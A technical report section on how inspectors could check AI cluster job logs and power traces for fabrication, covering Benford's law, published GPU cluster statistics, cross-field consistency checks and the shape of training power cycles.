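A useful test case is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. Let m be the mean of the base-10 logarithms and s their standard deviation. Only the fractional part of each logarithm affects the digits, so imagine cutting the bell curve at every whole number and stacking the pieces between 0 and 1. If the curve is wide, the pieces add up to an almost flat line, as Benford's law requires. If it is narrow, a bump remains. Benford (2020), in *Fourier Analysis and Benford Random Variables*, derives the height of the stack at each point u. (This Frank Benford is a grandson of the physicist.) To a close approximation, the height is

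g(u) = 1 + 2e^(−2π²s²) × cos(2π(u − m))

The law requires a height of exactly 1 everywhere, so the largest departure is about 2e^(−2π²s²). It shrinks very quickly as s grows.

| s | Ratio between the ends of the middle 95% of values | Largest departure from a flat line | Share of values beginning with 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 15 | 34% | 21.4% to 38.9% |
| 0.4 | 37 | 8.5% | 27.9% to 32.3% |
| 0.5 | 91 | 1.4% | 29.7% to 30.5% |
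| 0.6 | 225 | 0.2% | 30.1% |

The shares in the last column vary because they depend on the median, whose value depends on the unit. If s is 0.3 and the median job lasts an hour, 22.9 percent of the durations begin with 1 when measured in seconds, 24.0 percent in minutes and 35.2 percent in hours. Depending on the unit, an inspector could find too few 1s or too many in the same genuine log.

The departure from Benford's law is negligible when s is 1 or more. Dümbgen and Leuenberger (2007) prove in *Explicit Bounds for the Approximation Error in Benford's Law* that the law then gives the probability of any sequence of leading digits to within two parts in ten million.

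Cluster logs are large enough to reveal much smaller departures from Benford's law than most datasets can. King's College London's *HPC and sustainability* (2026) covers about 3.7 million jobs from the second half of 2025. In a log that size, the share of values beginning with 1 has a standard error of only 0.024 percentage points. Log-normal durations with s = 0.5, where s is the standard deviation of log10 duration, can miss the expected share by more than 15 standard errors, so a standard test would reject them even though every record is genuine. With s = 0.6, the gap is less than two standard errors, and the durations would usually pass.

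If failures occur at random and at a constant average rate, the gaps between them have an exponential distribution. *Benford's law for exponential random variables* (Engel and Leuenberger, 2003) shows that exponentially distributed numbers follow Benford's law only to within 0.03. The share of gaps beginning with 1 can therefore range from about 27 to 33 percent, depending on the average gap.

Real failures often cluster, and engineers then model the gaps between them with the Weibull distribution. When its shape parameter is 1, it is the exponential distribution, and a lower shape gives more very short and very long gaps. *The Weibull Distribution and Benford's Law* (Cuff, Lewis and Miller, 2014) gives a formula for how far the distribution departs from Benford's law. The largest term, which corresponds to the 34 percent in the log-normal case, is about 69 percent for a shape of 2, 11 percent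 for a shape of 1 and 3 percent for a shape of 0.75. It is negligible for a shape of 0.25. Clustered failures should therefore fit Benford's law better than failures that come at a steady rate.

Multiplying quantities can also improve the fit. Benford's grandson proves that if one quantity follows the law, its product with any independent positive quantity does too. Chip-hours are a job's duration multiplied by its chip count, so they should follow the law if the durations do, even though the chip counts do not. The proof does not apply if large jobs tend to run longer or shorter than small ones, which is quite likely.

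### How honest recording breaks the pattern

A time limit can make job durations deviate from Benford's law when they would otherwise fit it perfectly. Suppose a cluster's jobs would naturally last between 10 and 100,000 seconds, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A twelve-hour limit would stop 9 percent of them at 43,200 seconds, so their recorded durations would all begin with 4.

Polling, or checking for new events at fixed intervals, distorts the first digits in a different way. Suppose the gaps between hardware faults range from 10 to 10,000 seconds, again spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and a program checks for new faults once a minute. If it records the time of the check instead of the time of the fault, every recorded gap is a whole number of minutes. About 14 percent of the gaps become zero, which has no first digit, because both faults fall between the same two checks.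 A fifth of the remaining gaps become exactly 60 seconds.

| First digit | Benford's law | With a twelve-hour limit | With one-minute polling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 30.1% | 26.4% |
| 2 | 17.6% | 17.6% | 10.8% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 11.2% |
| 4 | 9.7% | 17.2% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 6.7% | 5.0% | 26.4% |
| 7 | 5.8% | 4.3% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 5.1% | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| 9 | 4.6% | 3.4% | 4.0% |

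Neither log contains falsified data, yet both would fail a test with a few hundred records. An analyst could remove the jobs that the scheduler stopped, as Eckhartt and Ruxton did with the capped times in animal experiments. This helps, but the log then has too few long jobs, and the missing run times would all have begun with 4 or a higher digit. The share of run times beginning with 1 therefore rises to 33.1 percent, and a test would still reject a log of ten thousand jobs.

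The size of the problem depends on how many jobs reach their limits. *Machine Learning-Based Runtime Prediction and Energy Optimization for HPC Job Scheduling* reports that half of 7.3 million completed jobs on Eagle, an American supercomputer, used less than 6.7 percent of their allowed time. This suggests limits rarely matter there, although a count of completed jobs may leave out jobs stopped by a limit.

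Polling mainly affects short gaps. An error of up to a minute rarely changes the first digit of a gap lasting several hours.

### Memory faults on Cielo and Astra

The most relevant tests on real machines come from Kurt Ferreira and Scott Levy of Sandia National Laboratories, who studied hardware faults rather than jobs. In *Characterizing Memory Failures Using Benford's Law* (2021), they calculated the number of seconds between consecutive memory faults on Cielo, a supercomputer of about 8,500 linked computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They used logs from May 2011 to May 2016.

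If a computer in Cielo could not correct a memory error, it halted, and the error went into an event log after the restart. Correctable errors went into a buffer, and a program collected them at intervals. Some could be lost when the buffer overflowed.

Gaps between uncorrectable faults followed Benford's law, while gaps between correctable faults fitted it less well. Ferreira and Levy also compared main memory (DRAM) with the faster memory inside the processors (SRAM), and permanent faults with transient ones, which disappear once new data overwrites the affected location.

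| Faults on Cielo | Fit to Benford's law | Suggested explanation for a worse fit |
|---|---|---|
| All uncorrectable | Good | |
| All correctable | Worse | Polling and lost errors |
| Uncorrectable, SRAM | Good | |
| Uncorrectable, DRAM | Poor | Few faults |
| Correctable, DRAM | Good | |
| Correctable, SRAM | Poor | Not known |
| Permanent | Better | |
| Transient | Worse | Mostly correctable, so affected by polling |

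Polling can distort digits severely, so it is a reasonable explanation for the worse fit of correctable faults. It is probably not the whole explanation, because correctable DRAM faults fitted well even though the computers logged them by polling too.

The evidence is also weaker than the conclusions suggest. Ferreira and Levy judged the fit of the real data by looking at plots and reported no test statistic for it. They withheld the number of faults because some of the logs were confidential, so readers can't calculate one themselves. Without the counts, nobody outside the project can tell whether the uncorrectable DRAM faults departed from the law or were too few to judge.

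A theoretical argument supports the main result. Ferreira and Levy calculated the expected first digits for exponential, Weibull and gamma distributions and found them close to Benford's law. Earlier work had found that these distributions described Cielo's memory errors reasonably well. But gaps that fit these distributions reasonably well can still fail a strict test of their first digits, as the 27 to 33 percent range for exponential gaps shows.

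In the later *Characterizing Per-Node Memory Failures Using Benford's Law* (2021), Ferreira and Levy report that correctable faults do follow the law if the gaps between them are measured separately on each computer instead of across all of Cielo. This is possibly because a single computer has faults much less often, so its gaps are longer and polling distorts them less. Pooling gaps from thousands of computers with different fault rates may also bring the digits closer to the law, much as Hill's theorem describes. The same genuine faults can therefore pass or fail the test, depending on how the gaps are measured.

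In *Characterizing Failures in HPC Using Benford's Law*, Ferreira and Levy (2022) also analyzed correctable faults recorded from January to September 2019 on Astra, a Sandia supercomputer with 2,592 linked computers. The gaps between faults followed the law less closely than Cielo's did. They attributed the looser fit to Astra's shorter record.

Ferreira and Levy also found that faults appeared to follow Benford's law but raw errors did not. A single fault, such as a broken memory cell, can produce an error every time a program reads the cell, so the number and timing of the errors depend on the program. They therefore suggest using the law to check whether a dataset lists faults or errors. Job logs could have a similar problem when one user submits the same experiment many times.

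*Using Benford's Law to Identify Unusual Failure Regions* (2023) turns the test into a monitor for Astra. The monitor examines a moving window of recent failures and estimates whether their pattern is unusual, so that operators can decide whether to change their precautions. A short window responds quickly but contains few gaps between failures, so chance has a larger effect on their digits. The paper describes the work as "still in its initial stages".

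### Unusual activity is not fabricated activity

Data from large online services also suggest that a sudden change in the digits can be informative. Maurus and Plant (2017), in *Let's See Your Digits*, found that measurements from Twitter, Wikipedia, YouTube and GitHub follow Benford's law, including the follower counts of people who are tweeting and the sizes of changes to Wikipedia pages. Their program, BenFound, tests such measurements continuously and raises an alarm when the digits stop following the law.

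Many of the alarms corresponded to spam, attempts to take over a hashtag, or denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a system with requests. For example, an attack from thousands of new accounts could fill the data with similar, very low follower counts. Maurus and Plant recommend using the method alongside other detectors, as a warning that takes little computation.

These results are less encouraging for an inspector than for security staff, because BenFound detected unusual behavior in genuine data. The spam and the attacks really happened, and the services recorded them correctly. A similar alarm on a cluster log might mean only that a team had launched a large batch of nearly identical jobs. An inspector could still use such an alarm to choose which week to ask about.

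### The missing test on an AI cluster

No published study appears to have tested whether the job records of an AI cluster follow Benford's law. The results from Cielo and Astra don't answer this question, because they concern memory faults, which don't depend on users' choices or time limits the way jobs do. Waiting times may also behave differently on AI clusters, because a training job usually needs all its chips at once and may have to wait for the last few while others sit idle.

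Researchers could make the comparison with existing data. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2019) describes two months of deep-learning jobs on a Microsoft cluster, and Microsoft has published the records. An analyst could calculate durations and waiting times, separate the jobs that finished on their own from those that were stopped, and test the first and second digits in each group. Repeating the tests for individual weeks and users would show how much the digit frequencies vary in a genuine log.

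If the genuine durations came close to Benford's law in every week, the law could serve as a rough screen for that cluster. Otherwise, the digit frequencies measured in those durations would be a better standard than the law, provided the inspected cluster ran similar jobs under similar limits.

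## What patterns do genuine job durations and submission times show?

Several companies and research centers have published cluster logs, or detailed statistics from them, that could serve as a reference distribution because nobody had a reason to falsify them. The largest comes from Alibaba Serverless Infrastructure (ASI), the Chinese company's shared AI cluster. *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes it. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta) describes a Japanese cluster that a single language-model project had to itself. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (Cochard and Simon, 2026) contains a year of job records from CC-IN2P3, a French computing center for particle physics. Its users mostly run jobs on CPUs, not GPUs, but few other public logs cover a whole year in such detail.

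Among the slightly older sources, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2025) covers two research clusters at Meta, RSC-1 and RSC-2. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (Hu, Ye et al., 2024) describes Acme, where the Shanghai AI Laboratory develops language models. The logs from PAI, Helios and Philly predate the boom in such models.

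| Log | Owner | Period | GPUs | Jobs | Median run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI | Alibaba | Six months, 2025 | 155,410 | 14 million | 5 hours |
| SAKURAONE | SAKURA internet | Dec 2024 to Mar 2025 | 800 | Not reported | Not reported |
| CC-IN2P3 | French physics institute | 2024 | 72 | 44.7 million | Not reported |
| RSC-1 and RSC-2 | Meta | 11 months, 2023–24 | 24,000 | 4 million | Not reported |
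| Acme | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mar to Aug 2023 | 4,704 | 1.09 million | 2 minutes |
| PAI | Alibaba | Jul and Aug 2020 | 6,742 | 1.26 million | 23 minutes |
| Helios | SenseTime | Apr to Sep 2020 | 6,416 | 3.36 million | 1.5 minutes |
| Philly | Microsoft | Oct to Dec 2017 | 2,490 | 96,260 | 12 or 26 minutes |

Even these basic figures depend on how analysts count. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) examined 96,260 Philly jobs and found that about 30 percent did not finish successfully. *Cross-System Analysis of Job Characterization and Scheduling in Large-Scale Computing Clusters* lists 117,325 jobs from a longer period and puts the share at about 40 percent. It gives a median run time of 12 minutes for Philly, while *MLaaS in the Wild* gives 26. About half of the jobs on Helios used no GPU, according to *Characterization and Prediction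 of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (2021), so any average for that cluster depends on whether the analyst includes them. Before comparing a lab's log with a published figure, an inspector has to select and count the records the same way the paper did.

None of these logs covers everything an AI lab does. ASI excludes the initial training of the largest models, which usually happens on separate clusters, and Acme excludes serving finished models to customers.

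### How long do jobs run, and on how many chips?

Most jobs are short and a few are very long. On PAI, half of all runs lasted less than 23 minutes, but a tenth lasted more than 4.5 hours. On Philly, a tenth of jobs lasted more than 25 hours and about 0.5 percent lasted more than a week. Jobs on SAKURAONE typically finished within tens of minutes, but 13.6 percent of those that used 17 to 32 eight-GPU machines ran for more than a week. A few such jobs can shift an average considerably, so medians and other percentiles are safer for comparing logs.

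A cluster's purpose seems to affect how long its jobs last more than its date does. Hu and colleagues calculated that the average job on Philly in 2017 lasted 12.8 times as long as the average job on Acme in 2023, which in 2024 suggested that jobs were getting shorter. The five-hour median on ASI does not fit that trend. Li and colleagues attribute it to ASI's long-running services and large training jobs, and note that 93 percent of Acme's jobs were short evaluations, which test a model during its development. A lab that claimed only to serve existing models would therefore need to explain a log full of two-minute jobs.

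Users ask for far more time than their jobs need. On Eagle, a US supercomputer, the median job ran for 10.6 minutes against a request of four hours, according to *Machine Learning-Based Runtime Prediction and Energy Optimization for HPC Job Scheduling*. At CC-IN2P3, the median completed job used about 10 percent of its time limit. Time limits should cluster at convenient values such as four hours, but a round run time is ordinary mainly when it matches the job's limit.

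An inspector can look for that coincidence by dividing each job's duration by its time limit. Jobs the scheduler stopped will pile up at 1 or just above it. At CC-IN2P3 they made up 1.2 percent of all jobs, or more than half a million records. On RSC-1, where no job may run longer than seven days, the share was 0.6 percent. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of 7,399 jobs on another GPU cluster, reports a high rate of timeouts, so the spike can be much larger.

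Chip counts are even less evenly spread. About 80 percent of jobs on Philly and Helios used a single GPU, as did more than 40 percent on RSC-1. Larger requests tend to fill whole machines, which often hold eight GPUs. Among failed jobs on Acme, the median request for many types of error was 256, 512 or 1,024 GPUs. Local habits also affect the counts. At CC-IN2P3, 89.9 percent of jobs used one processor core, and 12 cores was more common than 8 or 10. Requests have also grown since 2020. The median was one GPU on PAI, but it is two on ASI and four for ASI's generative AI jobs.

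### A few jobs use most of the GPU time

On Kalos, one of Acme's two clusters, 3.2 percent of GPU jobs were for pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a language model. These jobs used 94.0 percent of the GPU time. Evaluation jobs made up 92.9 percent of the jobs but used 0.8 percent of the time. The average pretraining job therefore used about 3,400 times as much GPU time as the average evaluation job.

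Other clusters show the same pattern less sharply. On SAKURAONE, 76.9 percent of jobs fit on one machine but used 1.8 percent of the GPU time, while the 3.3 percent of jobs on 17 or more machines used 73.3 percent. On Meta's clusters, more than 90 percent of jobs fit on one machine, and together they used less than a tenth of the GPU time. On RSC-1, jobs with at least 256 GPUs used over 66 percent of the GPU time.

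This concentration limits any test that gives each record equal weight. Kalos ran about 20,000 GPU jobs in six months, so about 640 were pretraining jobs. If a lab falsified one of them, the distribution of durations would shift by at most 0.005 percentage points, which no test could detect. But inspectors could check all 640 records individually by questioning the people who ran the jobs and comparing the records with electricity readings. That would cover 94 percent of the GPU time, but it could still miss a forbidden one-night experiment on 64 chips, since such a job might not be among the largest.

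### How do jobs end?

Many genuine jobs do not finish. The table gives shares of all jobs, with shares of GPU time in brackets where the sources report them.

| Cluster | Completed | Failed | Canceled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAKURAONE | Not reported | 16.9% (0.3%) | Not reported (73.5%) |
| CC-IN2P3 | 82.9% | 12.1% | 3.4% |
| RSC-1 | 59.8% (15.7%) | 23.7% (21.1%) | 4.2% (14.2%) |
| Acme | About 53% (20–30%) | About 40% (10%) | About 7% (over 60%) |

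On RSC-1, most of the remaining GPU time went to jobs that the scheduler stopped to make room for more important ones (preemption) and to jobs that faulty hardware interrupted.

The high share of canceled GPU time reflects normal practice. Konishi and colleagues explain that developers rarely know in advance how long a model needs to train, so they set a generous maximum, watch the results and stop the job when the model no longer improves. A log in which nearly every large training job ran to completion would not resemble the logs from SAKURAONE or Acme.

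A job's outcome is also related to its duration. At CC-IN2P3, failed jobs lasted a median of 38 seconds, often because a file or software library was missing. At Acme, one common type of programming error caused 620 failures, half of them within about 20 seconds. The 54 failures of the links between GPUs came after a median of two and a half hours and affected jobs with 800 GPUs on average. Someone who invented outcomes at the right overall rates but assigned them to jobs at random would not reproduce this relationship.

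### When do users submit jobs?

The simplest way to find a daily cycle is to count the submissions in each hour and average the counts by hour of the day. Zhang and colleagues did this for five systems in local time. On Helios, the averages ranged from about 10 jobs in the quietest hour to 110 in the busiest. On Philly, they ranged only from about 40 to just under 100 and were lower during office hours. CC-IN2P3 received somewhat more jobs on weekdays and during office hours, and few during holidays. PAI had an extra rush at midnight, mostly of small tasks. Programs that run on a timetable might explain this rush, although Weng and colleagues do not give a cause.

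Autocorrelation can reveal a cycle without any assumption about its busiest hour. It measures how closely each hour's count resembles the count k hours later:

r(k) = Σ (x_t − m)(x_{t+k} − m) ÷ Σ (x_t − m)²

where x_t is the count in hour t and m is the average count. A daily cycle produces a peak at k = 24, and a difference between weekdays and weekends adds one at k = 168. If the hourly counts in a six-month log were independent of each other, r would stay between about −0.03 and 0.03 at 95 percent of the values of k.

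Jobs also arrive in bursts. Users write scripts that submit many jobs at once, often for a parameter sweep, which repeats an experiment with different settings. On Acme, evaluation jobs typically arrive as a batch. Philly received a job every 67 seconds on average during the 75 days that Jeon and colleagues studied. If users had submitted jobs independently and at a constant rate, about 14 percent would have arrived within 10 seconds of the previous one, but Zhang and colleagues found that more than half did. Philly's daily cycle is too mild to explain the difference.

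Analysts measure burstiness with the index of dispersion, which is the variance of the counts divided by their average. Independent arrivals at a constant rate follow a Poisson distribution, for which the index is 1. RSC-1 received about 7,200 jobs a day, or 300 an hour, so with independent arrivals the hourly count would have a standard deviation of about 17. Now suppose that half of the jobs arrive singly and half in batches of 50. If the batches are independent of one another and each arrives within one hour, the index equals the average size of the batch to which a job belongs:

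0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 50 = 25.5

The standard deviation is then √(25.5 × 300), or about 87. A daily cycle also raises the index, so an analyst should compare the same hour of the week across many weeks. One busy user can dominate the result. At CC-IN2P3, a single user submitted 27.9 percent of the year's jobs, so Cochard and Simon present many of their statistics with and without that user's group.

Successive jobs from the same person tend to be alike, so near-duplicates in a job log are weak evidence of copying. Zhang and colleagues put a user's jobs in the same group if they used the same number of processors or GPUs and had run times within 10 percent of the group's average. A typical user's ten largest groups contained nearly 90 percent of that user's jobs. On PAI, 65 percent of tasks ran at least five times in two months.

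The order of these repetitions is more informative. If a user submits 100 five-minute tests followed by 100 ten-hour training runs, 198 of the 199 pairs of neighboring jobs have similar durations. Shuffling the durations among the jobs reduces that number to about 99, although the values themselves don't change. Comparing the real order with thousands of shuffled ones shows whether a log has the dependence between neighboring jobs that genuine users create.

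The scheduler's timing also affects the distribution of waiting times. At CC-IN2P3, the scheduler checks every 30 seconds for lower-priority jobs that it can start without delaying others. A job that can start at the next check is equally likely to wait any time from 0 to 30 seconds, and the distribution has visible steps at 30 seconds and one minute. Philly's scheduler tried for two to three minutes to collect all the GPUs for a job and, if it failed, tried again two minutes later, which probably produced steps as well. An inspector could check whether the recorded waits are consistent with the intervals in the scheduler's settings. Meta's scheduler may preempt a job only after two hours, so even a single record of a job preempted after 90 minutes would contradict the cluster's settings.

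### Which fields have to agree with each other?

The jobs running at any moment cannot use more chips than the cluster has. To check this, an inspector sorts all start and end times, adds a job's chips to a running total when it starts, and subtracts them when it ends. The inspector then compares the total with the cluster's capacity on that day, because capacity changes. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) shows that ASI grew from 111,321 to 155,410 GPUs during its six-month log. CC-IN2P3 added 28 machines on October 4, 2024, so a record that places a job on one of them in September must be wrong.

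Records invented independently of one another would often fail this check. Suppose a cluster has 1,000 chips and every job uses 100 of them, with eight jobs running on average. If the start times are random and unrelated, the number of jobs running at once follows a Poisson distribution and exceeds the cluster's limit of ten about 18 percent of the time. A real scheduler would have made the extra jobs wait.

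Totals are harder to interpret than moment-by-moment counts. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* calculates that ASI's machines supplied 588 million GPU-hours and that the recorded jobs demanded 255 million, or 43 percent. Li and colleagues report that jobs claimed 93 percent of the cluster's GPUs on average. The two figures probably cover different sets of jobs or machines, but an inspector with only these numbers might suspect the company of deleting half its log.

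Queues should grow when a cluster is full. A general rule called Little's law connects the relevant quantities:

average number of jobs waiting = jobs submitted per hour × average wait in hours

CC-IN2P3 received about 5,090 jobs an hour in 2024, and they waited 44 minutes on average, so an average of about 3,700 jobs should have been waiting at any time. If a separate monitoring program had recorded the queue length, an inspector could compare its average with this figure. Users also react to queues. On Philly, users requested just one GPU for nearly every job they submitted while more than 3,000 others were waiting, compared with less than 80 percent of jobs submitted when fewer than 1,000 were waiting.

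Jobs can wait even when chips are free. Philly divided its GPUs among 14 groups of users, and one group's jobs could wait while another's GPUs sat idle. On ASI, a large job may need all its GPUs to be close together on the network. Li and colleagues found that, at one point, the cluster had room to start eight jobs of 128 A100 chips each if the chips could be anywhere, but none if all 128 had to share a network switch. An unexplained wait is therefore worth asking the lab about, but it is weak evidence of fabrication.

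Hardware faults link otherwise unrelated job records. If a machine breaks down, every job on it should end at about the same time, whoever submitted it. A fault can also affect jobs on other machines. On one of Meta's clusters, a 1,024-GPU job restarted 35 times after hardware faults, and because it had high priority, the scheduler preempted 548 other jobs to make room for it. Planned maintenance can also end many jobs at once. CC-IN2P3 closed for maintenance on four days in 2024, and each time it killed and requeued all running jobs.

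Large jobs should meet such faults at a roughly predictable rate. For a job on N machines that runs for D days, the expected number is

N × D × r

where r is the number of faults per machine per day. Kokolis and colleagues estimate r at 0.0065 on RSC-1 and 0.0023 on RSC-2. SAKURAONE had 21 faults on 100 machines in three months, which also comes to about 0.0023, although not all of these ended a job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites 419 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or roughly 0.004 per machine per day if each machine held eight.

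At the lowest of these rates, training on 512 machines for 20 days would involve about 24 faults. If faults occur independently, the chance of having none is less than one in ten billion. A log showing such a run without interruption would be hard to believe, unless the training software can replace a broken machine without the scheduler's help. A fault may also be recorded as something else. On SAKURAONE, some faults led users to cancel their jobs by hand, so the scheduler recorded a cancellation.

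### Records that fail only in combination

The following made-up log comes from a cluster of eight machines with eight chips each. No two jobs may share a chip.

| Job | Chips | Machines | Submitted | Started | Ended | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | 32 | 1–4 | 09:00:12 | 09:00:31 | 13:10:44 | Completed |
| 502 | 4 | 5 | 09:20:05 | 09:20:27 | 11:45:09 | Machine failure |
| 503 | 4 | 5 | 09:41:50 | 09:42:06 | 12:20:33 | Completed |
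| 504 | 32 | 4–7 | 10:05:40 | 10:06:02 | 12:31:17 | Completed |
| 505 | 1 | 8 | 12:40:08 | 13:58:21 | 14:03:40 | Completed |

Each column looks ordinary. The chip counts are powers of two, the seconds show no pattern, most waits are under 30 seconds and one job in five fails. A test of any single column would flag nothing, even if the log continued this way for thousands of lines.

At 10:06:02, job 504 brings the running total of chips in use to 32 + 4 + 4 + 32 = 72, but the cluster has only 64. The machine column shows the same conflict: job 504 occupies machine 4, which job 501 has already filled, and machine 5, where jobs 502 and 503 are using all eight chips. On a cluster without chip sharing, these records cannot all be true.

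The machine failure is also suspicious. Machine 5 supposedly broke down at 11:45:09, but jobs 503 and 504 kept running on it for another 35 and 46 minutes. This could be innocent, since a fault in one chip could have ended job 502 alone and the scheduler could have labeled it too broadly. Job 505's 78-minute wait is even weaker evidence. Half of the cluster was free when the user submitted the job and nothing was running on machine 8, but the user might have reached a quota or asked for the job to start after another had finished.

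Honest logs can contain impossible totals too. Zhang and colleagues left out a public log from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) partly for this reason. MIT's cluster supposedly had 704 machines, but the log contained many jobs that requested more than that and apparently ran.

### How much do clusters differ?

Genuine logs differ so much between clusters that a log from one would often look fabricated by the standards of another. The median job on ASI lasts 150 times as long as the median job on Acme. On Helios, about 80 percent of jobs waited less than 10 seconds, while on Philly more than half waited at least 10 minutes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the daily pattern of submissions "should be identified per system and used only for that system".

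Clusters with the same owner also differ in these ways. Meta built RSC-1 and RSC-2 to the same design, but RSC-1 has nearly three times the hardware failure rate of RSC-2. Jobs with at least 256 GPUs take 66 percent of the GPU time on RSC-1 and 52 percent on RSC-2. At Alibaba, 6 percent of tasks on PAI specified a GPU model in 2020, while more than 99 percent of jobs on ASI do.

The lab's own earlier records would probably be a better standard, especially those from before an agreement gave it a reason to falsify them. But a cluster's workload also changes, sometimes quickly. On SAKURAONE, jobs on 17 to 32 machines were common from mid-January to early March 2025, while the project trained its main models. Jobs on 3 to 16 machines became more frequent from mid-February, probably because the team had begun adapting those models to specific tasks. An inspector who took January as the norm might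 have mistaken this ordinary change for an attempt to hide large jobs.

The study of Eagle suggests how quickly reference data can become outdated. It trained programs to predict how long jobs would run. The best one explained 60 percent of the variation in run times when tested on randomly chosen jobs from the same years as the training data. When the programs were trained on jobs from before 2022 and tested on later ones, the share fell to between 17 and 23 percent. The study attributes the drop to changes in users' behavior. Part of the drop may instead come from the random selection, which probably put near-identical jobs from one batch into both the training and the test data and so made prediction look easier than it is. In either case, an inspector should measure how much a lab's genuine logs vary from month to month before deciding how large a difference should raise an alarm.

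## What patterns do genuine utilization and power traces show?

A scheduler records a twelve-hour job on 64 chips as one line, but a monitoring program that measured each chip's power draw once per second would produce about 2.8 million readings for the same job. Anyone who fabricates that line also has to supply matching traces. Traces may also be easier to predict than job durations, because they depend more on hardware and software than on users' habits.

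### How does training shape a trace?

When a large model trains on many chips, each chip computes its share of a step and then exchanges results with the others before the next step begins. Chips draw a lot of power while they compute and less while they communicate, so their power draw rises and falls with every step. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, each cycle lasts about a second, and computation takes up 55 to 80 percent of it. Real cycles can be much slower. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measured power swings with periods from one second to tens of seconds.

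The depth of the swings varies too. The simulations assume that power draw falls by about 30 percent while the chips communicate, but according to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters can shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in a fraction of a second. An inspector can therefore require only that the cycle fits the declared model and hardware, not that it has a particular period or depth.

The cycle's length also drifts. No chip can start the next step until the slowest one has finished, so anything that delays one chip delays the whole job. Kimpson and colleagues cite measurements in which overheating chips, overloaded processors and congested network links cut training speed by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over the day shift the speed by another 1 or 2 percent, so a cycle that kept exactly the same length for a week would be hard to explain.

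*Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,079 training jobs that ran at ByteDance between January and May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs. The study simulated how long each job would have taken if equivalent operations had always taken the same time, and found that 42.5 percent of jobs took at least 10 percent longer than their simulated time. In a typical slow job, most steps were slowed by about as much as the job as a whole.

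Faulty machines were the main cause in only 1.7 percent of the slow jobs. More often, the chips had unequal amounts of work. Developers usually split a large model into stages, each on its own group of chips, and the last stage does an extra calculation. In 39.3 percent of jobs, that stage accounted for at least half of the slowdown. The length of the training texts also matters, because part of the work grows with the square of a text's length. One text of 32,000 tokens can take 32 times as much computing time as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens. The software combines texts at random, so a different group of chips may be the slowest at each step.

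Lin and colleagues timed operations and did not measure power draw, but their results suggest that chips in an overloaded last stage should spend more of each cycle computing, while the others spend more of it waiting. If text lengths cause the delay, different chips should finish last at different times. The traces of chips in one job should therefore rise and fall together, but not identically. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows this pattern in the measured power draw of eight machines that trained a 70-billion-parameter model. Power draw dropped on all eight machines together at regular intervals, and it also dropped on single machines, probably while they waited for results from other chips.

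Longer interruptions come from checkpoints, copies of the model's current state that let a job resume after a fault. *From Detection to Recovery* covers 55 days of training on a South Korean cluster with 504 GPUs. During stable training, utilization stayed above 99 percent except for brief dips about every 2 hours and 13 minutes, each coinciding with a burst of writing to storage. The interval between dips varied little, with a standard deviation of 5.4 minutes, but it rose to 3.3 hours when the developers switched to longer texts and fell to 1.4 hours when they lengthened the texts again. After a fault, the GPUs did little work while reloading the last checkpoint, which took a median of 31 minutes.

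At some honest data centers, these dips may not appear on an outside meter that reads the building's total power. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) proposes running flexible inference jobs when checkpoints reduce the power draw of training. The training chips' own traces would still contain the dips.

### Inference and idle chips

A chip that serves a language model reads the user's prompt in a short burst of heavy computation, then generates the answer one token at a time. Requests arrive irregularly, and the software regroups them at every step. Kimpson and colleagues therefore simulate inference as fluctuation with no fixed rhythm. They based this on how serving software works and have not checked it against measured traces. Some inference is probably more regular, since chips that only read prompts or run a large batch of evaluations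 may repeat the same computation in a steady cycle that resembles training.

An H100, a common NVIDIA chip, draws about 100 watts when idle and up to 700 under load. Even idle chips behave differently from day to day. Kimpson fitted a detector to one set of recordings and tested it on idle periods from two later days. It flagged 0.1 percent of the five-second windows on one day and 9 percent on the next.

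A chip can also sit idle while a job has it reserved. *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) covers 118,276 GPU jobs run on Perlmutter, an American supercomputer, in July 2024. In 14.1 percent of them, GPU utilization never rose above zero, so a trace with no activity is weak evidence that somebody replaced the real one. In most jobs, utilization was steady over time and similar across GPUs. When it differed across GPUs, the differences tended to be larger within a machine than between machines.

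The readings look this steady partly because Perlmutter's monitoring software took one every ten seconds, which is too slow to follow a one-second cycle.

### What do sampling, averaging and rounding remove?

To capture a cycle, a monitoring program needs more than two readings per cycle. With fewer, the cycle appears at the wrong speed, an effect called aliasing. If power draw rises and falls 0.9 times a second and the program takes one reading a second, the trace shows a slow wave that repeats every ten seconds, which an inspector could mistake for a real cycle.

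Many instruments also average the power draw over a short period before each reading. If the period lasts τ seconds and the cycle repeats f times a second, the share of the swing that survives is

|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

For a one-second cycle, averaging over a tenth of a second preserves 98 percent of the swing, and averaging over half a second preserves 64 percent. Averaging over a full second removes the swing entirely, because every reading covers one whole cycle. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the detection rate for training was 94 percent with half a second of averaging but only 32 percent with a full second.

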